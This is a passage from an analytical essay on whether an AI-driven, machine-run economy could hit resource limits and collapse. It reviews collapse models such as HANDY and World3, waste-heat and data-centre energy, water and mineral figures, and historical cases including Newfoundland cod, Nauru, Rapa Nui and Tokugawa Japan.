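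*Biophysical modeling of human and nature interactions* describes a version called HAN3DY, which comes closer to a machine-run economy because it adds capital, power, non-renewable resources and an adjustable elasticity of substitution. The paper still identifies a high rate of extraction as the ultimate cause of collapse.

### Climate, minerals and late changes of course

Savitsky, Burnett and Beckage (2025), in *Carbon, Climate, and Collapse*, connected HANDY to a simple climate model. In the combined model, wealth produces carbon emissions, which warm the planet. Warming slows the regrowth of nature and weakens plants' ability to absorb carbon, which leads to more warming. They ran the model 648 times, starting each run in 1850 and varying emissions and the resilience of ecosystems.

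All 540 runs with emissions above zero ended in collapse. Population peaked around 2100 and died out between 2394 and 2850. Resilient ecosystems delayed extinction but led to more warming, because people could keep emitting for longer.

These dates are not forecasts. Savitsky and her colleagues didn't calibrate the model to a particular dataset, and they count a society as collapsed only when it has less than one person left. The lowest nonzero emission rate they tried was about half the rate that reproduces today's emissions, so we can't tell from the runs alone what would happen at very low rates. People in the model also never change their behaviour or invent cleaner technology as temperatures rise. Savitsky and her colleagues argue that falling emissions would only delay collapse unless they reached net zero.

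Badoual and colleagues tested what happens if a society changes course late. Their version of HANDY has one social class and a separate stock of non-renewable resources. With a larger stock, the population peaks higher and declines later, and the society can look stable for a long time. But it still collapses if each person consumes more than one person can harvest from renewable sources.

In one run heading for extinction, cutting the extraction of renewable resources by 44% shortly before the end allowed nature to recover, but the population still died out because people kept consuming too much. The society survived when consumption was also cut to a basic minimum at the same time, though a slightly later change would have failed. After the crisis, people could return to their old habits without another collapse, because there were fewer of them and they no longer had non-renewable resources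 to fuel a boom.

The researchers imposed these changes, so the result shows that a late response can work but doesn't show that people would make one. *Resilience through adaptation* comes closer to modelling the response. It simulates individuals who gather energy from their environment and reproduce. If they can gather energy faster, they multiply beyond what the environment supports, and their numbers swing more and more widely until they die out. At one of the settings tested, the swings were smaller when the individuals could adapt, so adaptation gave some protection against the kind of pressure that more productive machines might create.

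### World3

World3, the model behind *The Limits to Growth*, is much larger. A team led by Donella and Dennis Meadows built it from earlier work by the engineer Jay Forrester. It simulates population, industry, farming, non-renewable resources and long-lasting pollution for the whole world from 1900 to 2100.

Two feedback loops drive growth in World3. Factories produce goods that people can invest in more factories, and a larger population has more children. Other loops work against growth, as machines wear out, mines become poorer and pollution damages crops and health. Many of these effects are delayed. In the original model, pollution takes about 20 years to do its full damage, and families take about as long to adjust the number of children they want when incomes change.

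In the standard run, industrial output peaks early in this century and then falls steeply. Population peaks some decades later. Output falls because obtaining resources takes a growing share of industrial capital as the stock shrinks. The share is 5% while at least 60% of the original stock remains, 20% when 40% remains, and 50% when 30% remains.

A simplified calculation shows how mining's rising need for capital can stop growth. Suppose an economy has 100 units of capital. Each unit not used for mining produces a third of a unit of goods a year. The economy reinvests 30% of those goods, and 7 units of capital wear out each year. If mining takes 5 units of capital, output is about 32, investment is 9.5 and the capital stock grows by 2.5. If mining takes 50 units, output is about 17, investment is 5 and the stock shrinks by 2. The stock then keeps shrinking each year, while the remaining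 ore gets harder to reach.

This kind of collapse can happen without a shortage of workers, so automation wouldn't rule it out. But it happens only if mining costs rise as steeply as the Meadows team assumed. If machines could find, extract and recycle materials so well that the share of capital in mining stayed near 5%, they would remove the cause of collapse in the standard run.

The Meadows team expected objections of this kind. When they doubled the initial stock of resources, industry grew for longer before pollution caused a collapse. They then added cleaner production, better harvests and birth control, and growth still ended before 2100. But they modelled much of this technology as a one-time improvement, such as cutting pollution per unit of output to a quarter in one run. Output growing at 3% a year would cancel that gain in 47 years, and at 30% a year in just over five. The dispute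 is therefore largely about whether technology improves once or keeps improving, as it might if machines did the research.

### Prices, data and parameters

Nordhaus made the best-known early criticism in a 1973 article, *World Dynamics: Measurement Without Data*, which examined Forrester's model, the predecessor of World3. He argued that Forrester had taken none of the model's relationships from data, and had left out technical progress and the prices that lead people to economise on scarce goods. When Nordhaus changed some of these assumptions, the predicted decline disappeared. Forrester and his colleagues replied that Nordhaus had misread the population part of the model by comparing one of its relationships with statistics that reflected several influences at once.

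World3 relied on more evidence than Forrester's model, but it also has no market prices. It treats all non-renewable resources as one stock, so it can't represent a switch from copper to aluminium. The rising cost of mining draws capital away from other uses, as a rising price would, but it doesn't encourage anyone to use less.

Badoual and colleagues object that models like World3 have so many variables and parameters that nobody can set them all realistically, which makes their long-term predictions doubtful. Supporters answer that World3 ends in collapse under many different assumptions. That is a good reply to doubts about a single parameter, but not to doubts about the structure that all the runs share, such as the absence of prices.

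### World3 compared with the record

Gaya Herrington's *Update to limits to growth* (2021) compared four scenarios from a later edition of World3 with data on population, food, industrial output, pollution and other measures. The data fitted two scenarios best. One starts with twice the resources of the standard run and ends in a collapse caused by pollution. The other has the same resources but adds exceptionally rapid technical progress, and output declines without collapsing. The scenario in which people deliberately stop growth and stabilise the world fitted worst.

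Several variables had hardly diverged between scenarios by 2020, so most scenarios fitted the record fairly well. Growth stops within a decade or two in both of Herrington's two best-fitting scenarios, but the data couldn't show which one the world was following. The two differ mainly in how fast technology improves, which is also what people disagree about in discussions of AI.

Two years later, in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, Arjuna Nebel and colleagues adjusted World3's parameters to match the data more closely. The new version still overshot and collapsed, but most of its peaks were higher and came a few years later. Using data to choose the parameters answers part of Nordhaus's complaint. But the recalibration starts from the standard scenario, so it doesn't show whether a version of World3 without a collapse could have fitted the same record equally well.

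Data from a period of growth can't show whether that growth will end in collapse. Suppose three economies have each grown from 100 to 200. One will keep growing, one will level off at 250, and one will reach 250 and then fall to 80. A model of any of them could fit the past perfectly. The first starts to look different from the other two only when their growth slows, and those two look alike until one of them declines. World output is still growing by about 3% a year, but this doesn't yet contradict the recalibrated model, which projected a decline in the years after 2023. If industrial output and food per person kept rising through the 2030s, that would be strong evidence against the model.

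Later simulations also include politics. ScienceBlog's *Two Futures Face Humanity* describes a study that uses Earth4All, a more recent world model, to project human wellbeing to 2100. In its "Too Little Too Late" scenario, inequality keeps rising and warming passes 2°C. Inequality and environmental damage make each other worse and weaken governments' ability to deal with either. This would link the resource route to the consent route, but a simulation can only show what follows if inequality does weaken governments in this way.

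### What turns a ceiling into a collapse

A delay in responding to a resource limit can by itself force use to fall rather than level off. Suppose a resource can supply 100 units a year indefinitely, and people need five years to cut back after passing that level. If use grows by 3% a year, it reaches 116 before they respond and must then fall by 14%. If it grows by 30% a year, it reaches 371 and must fall by 73%. Use could exceed the sustainable level only by drawing down a stock, such as groundwater or a mature forest. Even the larger fall might not be a collapse by Tainter's test, because if the resource was undamaged, use would return to its level five years before the peak.

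Open access makes it harder to keep extraction within sustainable limits. In HANDY, one extraction rate supports the largest possible population, and a single owner who wanted a lasting harvest could choose a rate close to it. The commoners have no way to make that choice, and each islander in Brander and Taylor's model harvests as though nobody would need the forest later. Ownership helps only if the owner wants the resource to last, and high interest rates would make that less likely for slow-growing resources.

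Most of these simulations also fix people's behaviour in advance. *Minimal Models of Human-Nature Interaction* (Motesharrei, 2014) includes an exception, a model of the water supply around Phoenix, Arizona, in which planners choose how many months of water to hold in reserve and withdrawals depend on how much is left. A large reserve protects the long-term supply but requires people to use less during a drought. The same kind of rule could apply to the electricity or water that machines use. Software could respond to a shortage within minutes, so most of the delay would come from agreeing on the rule and building alternatives.

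The last condition is permanent damage. In one set of runs, Badoual and colleagues let a growing population reduce nature's maximum size. If nature recovered after the population fell, even with a delay, the society eventually recovered too, but if nature stayed at its lowest level, the population died out. Permanent damage lowers the limit on use, so cutting use back to the old limit is no longer enough. Such damage would reduce a machine-run economy's total output only if it affected something the machines needed and couldn't replace.

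## Physical limits and measured resource use

Simulations of overshoot assume a limit and show what happens when an economy passes it. Estimating how far away the real limits are requires physics and measurement. The Earth receives a known amount of sunlight and can lose heat only by radiating it into space, so we can calculate how much energy people could use before sunlight ran short or the planet became too hot. At current growth rates, those limits are centuries away, but some writers argue that growth driven by AI could reach them within a lifetime.

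### A calculation that ends in 67 years

The most alarming figure comes from *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026). Nachtrieb is at the MIT Sloan business school, and Smith works for the rocket company Blue Origin. They conclude that "building solar collection in space is the obvious next step", which would bring business to rocket companies like Blue Origin, but their arithmetic is easy to check.

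They calculate the time until energy use reaches a limit as

t = k / r,

where r is the yearly growth rate and k is the natural logarithm of the number of times energy use can multiply before it reaches the limit. If it can grow 22,000-fold, k is about 10. At 1% growth it would reach the limit in 1,000 years, and at 15% in 67.

The 22,000-fold limit is the point at which waste heat would boil the oceans. The Earth absorbs about 3.8 million exajoules (EJ) of sunlight a year, while people use 633 EJ of energy. A hotter planet radiates more heat, in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, so

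k = ln[(absorbed sunlight / human energy use) × ((373 / T₀)⁴ − 1)].

Water boils at 373 kelvin, and T₀ is the starting temperature. A k of 10 requires a T₀ of 255 kelvin (−18 °C), the temperature the Earth's surface would have without a greenhouse effect. The real surface averages about 288 kelvin, and starting from there shortens the time slightly, to 62 years.

If energy use grew by 15% a year, in about 60 years it would equal all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Nachtrieb and Smith also consider fusion fuelled by deuterium, a form of hydrogen found in seawater. The deuterium in the oceans holds over twenty million times as much energy as all the world's coal, oil, gas and uranium. At 15% growth it would last about 147 years, but the Earth would boil 80 years before the deuterium ran out.

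The growth rate is the weak part of the calculation. The 15% is Nachtrieb and Smith's figure for the recent growth of electricity use in data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI and other online services. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, put this growth at 12% a year over the five years to 2024, according to The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025). Data centres used only about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, but the calculation applies their growth rate to all 633 EJ, including the fuel for cars, furnaces and home heating. Bloomberg's *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says* (2026) reports that world electricity demand rose by 3% in 2025, about 2.3 times as fast as total energy demand, which therefore grew by about 1.3%.

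If energy use grows at 15% a year in data centres alone, starting from the roughly 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) they used in 2024, the same formula gives 107 years. At 12% it gives 134. Starting from a base over 400 times smaller adds only 40 years at 15%, because growth at that rate multiplies energy use 400-fold in that time.

A more serious objection is that the growth would have to continue for a century, by which time data centres would use about nine million times as much electricity as in 2024. Nachtrieb and Smith's formula leaves out four things that they say could slow AI down: higher electricity prices, more efficient hardware, a shift from training models to running them, and a shortage of human-written text to train on.

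### Dangerous warming comes before boiling

People would be in serious trouble long before the oceans boiled. An equation from Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, gives the warming from waste heat alone:

ΔT / T₀ = (1 + 4Q / ((1 − A)S))^(1/4) − 1.

ΔT is the rise in temperature, Q is the heat people release per square metre of the Earth's surface (now about 0.04 watts), S is the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere (1,360 watts) and A is the share of sunlight the Earth reflects (0.3). A rise of 3 °C requires a Q of about 10 watts, or roughly 250 times present energy use. The equation also matches an earlier estimate in *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications* (2018) that 7 °C of warming would require 1.2 × 10¹⁶ watts.

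The table applies the equation to larger rises and to growth of 15% a year.

| Warming from heat alone | Energy use compared with today | Years if all energy use grows 15% | Years if only data centres grow 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 °C | 250 times | 37 | 77 |
| 6 °C | 520 times | 42 | 82 |
| 12 °C | 1,070 times | 46 | 87 |
| 85 °C (boiling) | 11,000 times | 62 | 102 |

These figures leave out feedbacks, such as melting ice that exposes darker ground. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps about 4 watts per square metre, and climate scientists' best estimate is that this eventually warms the planet by about 3 °C, feedbacks included. If waste heat had the same effect per watt, about 100 times present energy use would cause the same warming. With energy use growing at 15% a year, counting the feedbacks brings the date forward by only six years.

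Energy use has grown by 2.1% a year since 1964. At that rate, it would reach 250 times the present level in about 260 years. *Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society* (2014) similarly projected about 3 °C of warming from waste heat within a few hundred years. For now, carbon dioxide causes far more warming than waste heat. Balbi and Lingam put the warming effect of greenhouse gases at 2.7 watts per square metre, nearly 70 times that of waste heat.

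Balbi and Lingam cite research suggesting that rapid warming of about 6 °C could destroy much of the world's biodiversity, and that warming of 12 °C could make large areas uninhabitable for people and most other mammals. Many machines could keep working in such heat, so in a machine-run economy, warming could ruin people's living conditions well before it reduced total output.

The amount of heat that energy use adds depends heavily on the energy's source. Coal, oil, gas, nuclear fission and fusion all release energy that would otherwise have stayed stored. A power station that converts 40% of its fuel's energy into electricity adds 2.5 units of heat for every unit of electricity, including the electricity itself, which also ends up as heat. Wind, hydroelectric and tidal power add little or no new heat, because they use energy that was already moving through the air and water.

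Solar panels add heat only if they reflect less sunlight than the ground they cover. If a panel reflects 10% of the sunlight and converts 20% into electricity, and the ground beneath it reflects 20%, the panel adds about half a unit of heat per unit of electricity. It adds none if the ground is as dark as the panel. Mirrors in space that redirected sunlight to the Earth would add heat. Computers in orbit would avoid heating the Earth by releasing their heat into space, provided their power was also generated there.

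### Electricity for AI

Data centres used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, 17% more than in 2024, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. That was about 1.7% of the world's electricity use and 0.3% of its total energy use. The IEA expects data centres to use 950 TWh in 2030, around 3% of the world's electricity.

Much of this electricity goes to services other than AI. Reuters' *AI to double data centre power and water consumption by 2030* (2026) reports that researchers at the United Nations University estimated total use in 2025 at 448 TWh and attributed a fifth of it to AI. They expect total use to reach 945 TWh by 2030, with AI accounting for 40%, according to Zawya's *AI to double data centre power and water consumption by 2030*. AI's use would quadruple in those five years but still be just over 1% of the world's electricity.

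In a few places, data centres' electricity demand is much higher than the world average. In the United States, data centres accounted for about half of the growth in electricity use in 2025, according to the IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand*. *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* (2026) notes that almost half of American data-centre capacity is in five regions. In Britain, 140 proposed data centres could together need 50 gigawatts (GW), according to the IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*. That is 5 GW more than the country's current peak demand, though developers often propose projects they never build.

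A lack of equipment is holding these projects back more than a lack of energy. *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026) lists shortages of gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, transmission lines, computer memory and chip packaging. Orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025, and the IEA expects the shortage of memory used in AI chips to last until at least the end of 2027.

Some American data centre developers plan to build their own gas-fired power stations rather than wait for a grid connection. Kauf counts 47 GW of such projects, but satellite images show that only about a fifth have begun to clear land. To keep power reliable, the stations also need 30% to 70% more capacity than the data centres use. The IEA thinks that these shortages make very rapid growth before 2030 less likely, but that investment in more factories could allow faster growth afterwards.

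### Water, land and minerals

Estimates of AI's water use differ widely because researchers count different things. Some count withdrawal, which is all the water taken from a river, well or pipe, and others count consumption, which is the part that doesn't return, mostly because it evaporates. Estimates also differ in whether they include only the water that cools the computers or add the water that power stations use to generate their electricity.

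The consultancy Arup cites an IEA estimate that data centres consume 560 billion litres of water a year, rising to 1,200 billion by 2030. A projection reported in Down To Earth's *Data centre water consumption could triple to 644 billion litres by 2030* is about half as high. The United Nations University's figures, reported by Travel Tomorrow, are much larger. It estimates that generating data centres' electricity took about 4.5 trillion litres in 2025 and that the total could reach 9.3 trillion by 2030. People withdraw roughly 4,000 trillion litres of fresh water a year, mostly for farming, so even the highest of these figures is less than a quarter of 1% of that.

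Water is expensive to move far, so local supplies matter more than the world total. In The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, Google's water use more than quadrupled between 2012 and 2024 and reached about a third of the city's supply, according to *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026). The city now plans to enlarge a reservoir. In Newton County, Georgia, residents face a 33% rise in water rates over two years as the county upgrades its pipes and treatment plants. Data centres need the most cooling in hot weather, when rivers are low and households use more water. *Position* (2026), a paper on the environmental footprint of open-source AI, cites an analysis of 14,000 data-centre sites that found one in four may face greater water scarcity by 2050.

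Companies can avoid much of this water use. Down To Earth reports that Amazon's cloud business used 2.85 litres per kilowatt-hour in Jakarta in 2025 but only 0.02 in Stockholm, where the air is cooler. Firms short of water can cool without it even in hot places, but this usually takes more electricity.

Land is even further from a global limit. The United Nations University expects the land footprint of data centres to grow from 6,900 square kilometres in 2025 to more than 14,500 by 2030. That would be about 0.015% of the world's habitable land.

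Minerals have a similar problem to electrical equipment. The ore exists, but refined metal can be hard to get. The United States government lists eighteen materials, which it calls the "Electric Eighteen", as critical to energy technology until 2035. Arizona State University (2026) describes the limits on their supply as "less geological than industrial". The main difficulty is turning ore into materials pure enough for batteries, magnets and chips. Much of that processing takes place in China, which has restricted some exports. Amoah, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *AI’s Hidden Mineral Crisis*, expect power lines, electrical equipment and processing plants to cause more trouble than the minerals in AI chips.

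New mines are also slow to open. *Physical limits to net-zero* estimates that delays in mining could add 355 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, roughly nine years of current emissions, by slowing the move away from fossil fuels. A shortage caused by such delays limits how fast an economy can grow, even if the ground holds enough metal for a much larger one. Unlike a shortage caused by exhaustion, it can end when new mines and refineries open.

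### How fast automated industry could grow

AI's use of resources today is a poor guide to a machine-run economy, where machines would also build factories, power stations and more machines. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) estimates how fast such an economy could grow without any new technology. He uses American government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, such as the ore, electricity and machinery that an aluminium smelter needs. He then replaces workers with robots and computer chips and calculates how quickly the whole system could produce a copy of itself.

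He finds that physical output could double about once a year, or in well under two years allowing for construction time. If people consumed half the output and reinvested the rest, it would double every 20 months. Robots add little to the cost. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock and does the job of someone paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks.

The start would be slower, because few robots exist and the factories that make them are small. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double and another two to double again. That is still far faster than the IEA expects, but the current turbine shortage doesn't refute his forecast. Turbine makers expand slowly partly because they need skilled workers and fear that demand won't last. Automation would remove the need for skilled workers but not the fear about demand.

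Binder expects only oil to run short, once the economy is several times larger. Without fossil fuels, output would double closer to every two years, because solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants take more capital. He thinks minerals would matter less, since mining accounts for only about 1% of output and even a large rise in its costs would do little to slow growth. But his calculation leaves out depletion, which eventually stops growth in World3 by raising the cost of mining. If mining took ten times as much effort per tonne, its share of output would rise to about 9%, which the economy could bear. At a hundred times the effort, its share would be about half.

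*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, also expects output to double every few years or even months. In one example, an automated factory can copy itself in two years and the owners devote 75% of their factories to building more, so the number of factories doubles about every two and a half years. The paper expects growth to continue "up to a very high plateau" because so much energy and material is still unused.

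The plateau may be high, but an economy growing this fast would soon reach it. At one doubling a year, energy use would be 256 times higher eight years after machines have taken over the whole economy, enough for 3 °C of warming if the energy comes from nuclear power or fossil fuels. After about thirteen doublings, energy use would exceed all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. New technology could reduce the energy needed for each unit of output, but it would have to do so very quickly.

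*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) illustrates a much slower path, in which computers can do all mental work after about 12 years but physical work only after 92. The gap comes from the assumption that physical tasks need ten million times as much computing. The example also starts from a world total of 10²² calculations a year, which is too low because one leading AI chip running at full speed can do about three times as many, so 92 years is not a realistic estimate. Robots' current trouble with unstructured surroundings is better evidence that the expansion could start late.

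### Whether output can grow without more energy

How soon these limits matter depends on how much energy and material each unit of output requires. Decoupling means that output grows faster than resource use. It is relative if resource use still rises and absolute if resource use falls. In 2025 the world economy grew by about 3% and energy demand by about 1.3%, so the decoupling was relative.

In 2020, Helmut Haberl and colleagues reviewed 835 studies of how economic growth relates to resource use and emissions. They found that material use and carbon emissions often grew more slowly than the economy, but rarely fell while it grew. Some rich countries had cut their carbon emissions as their economies grew, though the cuts were smaller when emissions from making imported goods were included. This evidence counts against the idea that resource use naturally levels off as countries get richer.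 Falling emissions don't necessarily mean that energy use is falling, because people can switch from coal to wind and use as much energy as before.

Energy efficiency gains at past rates would do little to slow the growth of a machine-run economy's energy demand. If output per unit of energy kept improving by 1.7% a year, as it did in 2025, while output grew by 30% a year, energy use would grow by about 28% a year and reach 250 times its present level in under 23 years. Energy use would stay flat only if output per unit of energy also rose by 30% a year.

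The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. But the electricity used by AI-focused data centres rose by 50% in 2025, as more people used AI and used it for harder work. Generating a video or having an AI system carry out a long series of steps can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text reply.

Part of this increase is a rebound effect. Suppose a driver buys a car that needs half as much fuel per kilometre and then drives 20% more. Fuel use falls by 40% instead of 50%, so the rebound is a fifth of the expected saving. Paul Brockway and colleagues reviewed 33 studies in 2021 and concluded that rebound across a whole economy may cancel more than half of the energy savings from better efficiency. This supports O'Neill and colleagues' doubt that efficiency alone would protect the environment, but it doesn't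 show that savings always disappear. AI's total energy use has risen despite huge savings per task, though new abilities would have attracted some users even without those savings.

The IEA expects faster growth from AI to raise world energy demand by only 1% to 4% in 2035. It assumes that most of the extra output will be in services and in rich countries, where growth takes relatively little energy. It also estimates that AI could save over 13 EJ a year by then, about 3% of final energy consumption, if industry and other users adopted it widely. The two effects could roughly cancel out. But the demand estimate concerns AI that makes office work more productive, and an economy of self-building factories would use far more energy per unit of output.

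The atmospheric scientist Tim Garrett doubts that real decoupling has happened. In *Will growth transition to collapse?* (2018), he compares energy use with the sum of all past world output, adjusted for inflation, which he calls civilisation's net worth. Between 1970 and 2015, each additional $1,000 of this wealth, in 2005 dollars, came with another 7.1 watts of continuous energy use, a ratio that varied by only a couple of percent. He argues that comparing energy use with a single year's output is misleading because energy maintains everything people have built up over history. If he is right, a lasting fall in the energy supply would bring a matching fall in the economy's value.

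The ratio's striking steadiness is weak evidence of a physical law. A sum of all past output rises smoothly because each new year adds only a little, and energy use also rose fairly smoothly over those 45 years. Two such series can keep nearly the same ratio for decades without one causing the other. According to Garrett, wealth was growing by up to 2.3% a year. If it kept growing at that rate while energy use grew at its 2025 rate of 1.3%, the ratio would fall by about a tenth within a decade.

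Garrett's measure of wealth also never shrinks while the economy produces anything. A factory demolished in 1950 still counts in full, although nobody has to heat or repair it. World energy use, by contrast, fell in 2009 and 2020. To describe a collapse with this measure, Garrett would also need to say how wealth is lost.

Even if Garrett's ratio of energy use to accumulated wealth held exactly, energy use would at first lag far behind explosive growth in output, because a year's output is only about 2.3% of accumulated wealth as Garrett defines it. If output grew by 30% a year, it would be about 14 times larger after ten years, but wealth, and therefore energy use, would only have doubled. After twenty years, output would be 190 times larger and energy use about 18 times larger. By then, energy use would be growing almost as fast as output.

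### Why a limit alone doesn't cause a collapse

An economy that has put solar panels in every suitable place can continue to use the same amount of energy each year because sunlight keeps arriving. It has reached a ceiling on its energy use, but its output need not fall.

Waste heat works in much the same way. A machine stops producing heat as soon as someone switches it off, whereas carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries after people stop burning fuel. The oceans would take much longer to cool, and some damage, such as the loss of species, would be permanent. Still, people could see from temperature records that they were approaching the heat limit, and they could stop expanding the economy or switch to energy sources that add less heat.

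Output falls only if something else also goes wrong, such as the late response that causes overshoot in the simulations. The physicist Tom Murphy, who has long warned of collapse on his blog Do the Math, describes another danger, which he calls the energy trap. Building new energy sources takes energy, so a society that waits until its fuel is running out has to cut its other energy use even further to build replacements.

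Suppose an economy uses 100 units of energy a year and its fuel supply starts to fall by 5 units a year. To replace the lost energy, it must build enough solar panels each year to supply another 5 units. If panels take one year to produce as much energy as was used to make them, building them uses 5 units a year. The energy left for everything else drops to 90 units and stays there until the economy has replaced its fuel. If panels took eight years, only 55 units would be left. Most solar panels now take one or two years, so the shortage would mean some hard years but not a collapse. The shortage would be smaller if the economy began building panels before its fuel declined.

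## Past cases of exhausted resources and failed societies

Past shortages are the only direct evidence of whether people will respond in time when a resource runs low. Neither physics nor a simulation can show this. In some shortages, people used up what they lived on despite clear warnings, while in others they changed their behavior or managed without the resource.

### Newfoundland's cod

For centuries, crews in small boats fished for cod off Newfoundland, in eastern Canada. Before the 1950s they rarely took more than 300,000 tonnes a year from the main stock, northern cod. Then factory trawlers arrived from Europe with huge nets, freezers and sonar for finding shoals. The catch reached about 810,000 tonnes in 1968 and fell by more than 80% over the next ten years.

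Ships from any country could fish most of these waters until 1977, when Canada took control of the sea out to 200 nautical miles. A single government could then have stopped the overfishing, but it instead helped Canadian companies expand their trawler fleets. Its scientists estimated the stock partly from how much the trawlers caught per hour. This figure stayed high as the stock shrank because crews used sonar to find the remaining shoals. Inshore fishermen, who depended on cod coming close to land, noticed the decline much earlier than the scientists did and asked for lower quotas.

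In 1989 the scientists realised that they had badly overestimated the stock, and advised a catch limit of about 125,000 tonnes. Ministers feared job losses and allowed 235,000. By 1992 the stock had fallen to about 1% of its historic size, and Canada closed the fishery. Unusually cold water may have made the decline worse, but most researchers mainly blame overfishing.

About 30,000 people lost their jobs, roughly one in eight of the province's workers, and its population fell by about a tenth over the following decade. But Newfoundland's total output didn't collapse. Crab and shrimp multiplied once there were few cod to eat them, and by the end of the 1990s the province's total catch was worth more than before the closure. Federal aid and offshore oil also helped. Canada reopened a small commercial cod fishery in 2024, after 32 years.

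Better machines sped up the depletion of the fish and hid it, which is a concern for an economy that would use far better ones. Ending open access wasn't enough to protect the fish, because the government that controlled them was under pressure to protect jobs. That pressure would be weaker with a machine-run fleet, which would employ few people, but the fleet's owners would still want profits.

### Nauru's phosphate

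Nauru, a Pacific island with about 12,600 people, depended almost entirely on exporting phosphate rock for fertiliser. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, more than 35 million tonnes had left the island by independence in 1968. The new government knew that the remaining phosphate would last only a generation or two, and a trust invested part of the income. *Nauru* (Howes and Surandiran, 2021) cites an estimate that output per person reached A$50,000 in 1975, second only to Saudi Arabia.

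At its peak the trust held over A$1.7 billion, or about A$170,000 for each of roughly 10,000 people. If it had earned 3% a year after inflation, it could have paid everyone A$5,100 a year indefinitely. But the government spent most of its phosphate income on consumption and high public wages, contrary to Hartwick's rule, and often invested the rest badly. It bought cruise ships, aircraft and foreign hotels, and backed a disastrous London musical about Leonardo da Vinci.

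Nauru's phosphate exports in the 1990s were worth little more than a fifth of their 1970s value, after adjusting for inflation. The trust shrank from A$1.3 billion in 1990 to A$0.3 billion in 2004, when the government was deep in debt and struggling to pay its bills. Income per person was only about US$2,500 in 2007, going by Howes and Surandiran's figures. This isn't strictly comparable with the 1975 estimate, but Nauru had clearly lost most of its income.

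Incomes then rose almost fivefold by 2020, with little help from phosphate or economic reform. Australia paid Nauru to hold asylum seekers, and the detention centre provided 58% of government revenue in 2019/20, even though the number of asylum seekers had fallen from 1,233 to 211. Nauru and seven other Pacific countries also agreed in 2010 on common licences for foreign tuna boats. Nauru's licence income almost tripled in six years, helped by high tuna prices. The IMF put output per person at US$13,592 in 2024.

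Nauru's economic decline was large enough to count as a collapse, though it may not have lasted a full generation. The decline ended because richer countries spent money there. A machine-run economy that covered the whole world would have no outside customers to help it recover. The tuna agreement is more encouraging because eight governments managed to control access to a resource that foreign fleets wanted.

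### Rapa Nui's trees

Rapa Nui, or Easter Island, became the best-known warning about exhausted resources largely through Jared Diamond's book *Collapse* (2005). Diamond argued that the islanders cut down their forest, partly to move their giant statues, and then had no wood for seagoing canoes. He argued that hunger then led to war and cannibalism. In his account, the population reached about 15,000 before collapsing in the 1600s. European visitors in the 1700s estimated it at 1,500 to 3,000.

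The archaeologists Terry Hunt and Carl Lipo agree that Easter Island's forest disappeared, but they argue that rats brought by the first settlers ate the palm seeds and kept the trees from growing back, and that the population was never much larger than the one Europeans found. In *Approximate Bayesian Computation of radiocarbon and paleoenvironmental record shows population resilience* (2021), they and three colleagues tested four models of the island's population against radiocarbon dates. There were too few dates to show which model was best, but none of the fitted models had a collapse before Europeans arrived.

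DNA now provides a separate test of whether the population collapsed. *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas* (Moreno-Mayar, Sousa da Mota and colleagues, 2024) sequenced the genomes of 15 islanders whose remains had been in a Paris museum. A sharp fall in population leaves traces in the DNA of later generations, because they descend from fewer people. The researchers simulated many possible histories and compared the resulting genetic patterns with the real ones. Histories in which only 10% to 50% of the population survived the 1600s didn't fit. In the best match, the population grew slowly until the 1860s without falling.

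This is strong evidence against the crash Diamond described, and against the population decline of more than half in Brander and Taylor's model. It doesn't rule out a smaller decline, and the researchers point out that DNA can't measure damage to the environment. The islanders did lose their wood, and without it they could no longer make long voyages. Their leaders might have protected some trees, but they could have done little about the rats. The documented population crash began later, in the 1860s, when Peruvian slave raiders kidnapped a third of the islanders. Smallpox followed, leaving about 110 people. A society can therefore exhaust an important resource and survive, at least if it can still grow food.

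### Japan's forests

Japan came close to a similar shortage in the seventeenth century. After long civil wars, construction boomed under the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers who governed from 1603 to 1868. Lords built castles and towns out of wood, and Edo, now Tokyo, grew into one of the largest cities in the world. When fire destroyed much of Edo in 1657, rebuilding it took still more timber. Loggers had soon cut most of the accessible old forest, and soil from the bare hillsides clogged rivers and worsened floods.

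The historian Conrad Totman traced the response in *The Green Archipelago* (1989). In 1666 the shogun's government warned of the erosion and told people to plant seedlings. Over the following decades, the government and regional lords closed forests, posted guards and rationed timber, partly by social rank. Villagers and merchants later planted cedar and cypress for sale, often in return for a share of the proceeds. People also burned more coal and fertilised fields with fish instead of forest leaves. The population levelled off rather than collapsing, and stayed near 30 million from the 1720s to the mid-nineteenth century.

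Japan had advantages that many societies lack. Heavy rain and volcanic soil helped trees grow back, and there were few sheep or goats to eat the seedlings. Many lords expected their heirs to rule the same land, so they had a reason to wait for the trees to grow. The response hurt poor villagers, who lost access to woods they had used for fuel. Japan also had plenty of time for the response to work. A cedar might take fifty years to reach a useful size, and in that time an economy growing by 30% a year would become about 500,000 times larger.

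### Rome and the cost of complexity

A shortage of one resource explains much less about the fall of large states. Joseph Tainter, whose definition of collapse is the usual starting point, argued in 1988 that societies solve problems by becoming more complex, and that each addition eventually brings smaller benefits. Suppose a kingdom spends 10 units on canals and officials and gains 50. Three further investments of 10 bring gains of 20, 10 and then 4. The whole system is still worthwhile, because it costs 40 and brings 84, but the last investment costs more than it brings and leaves the kingdom with less to spare when a drought or invasion comes. A province might then be better off leaving than paying its taxes.

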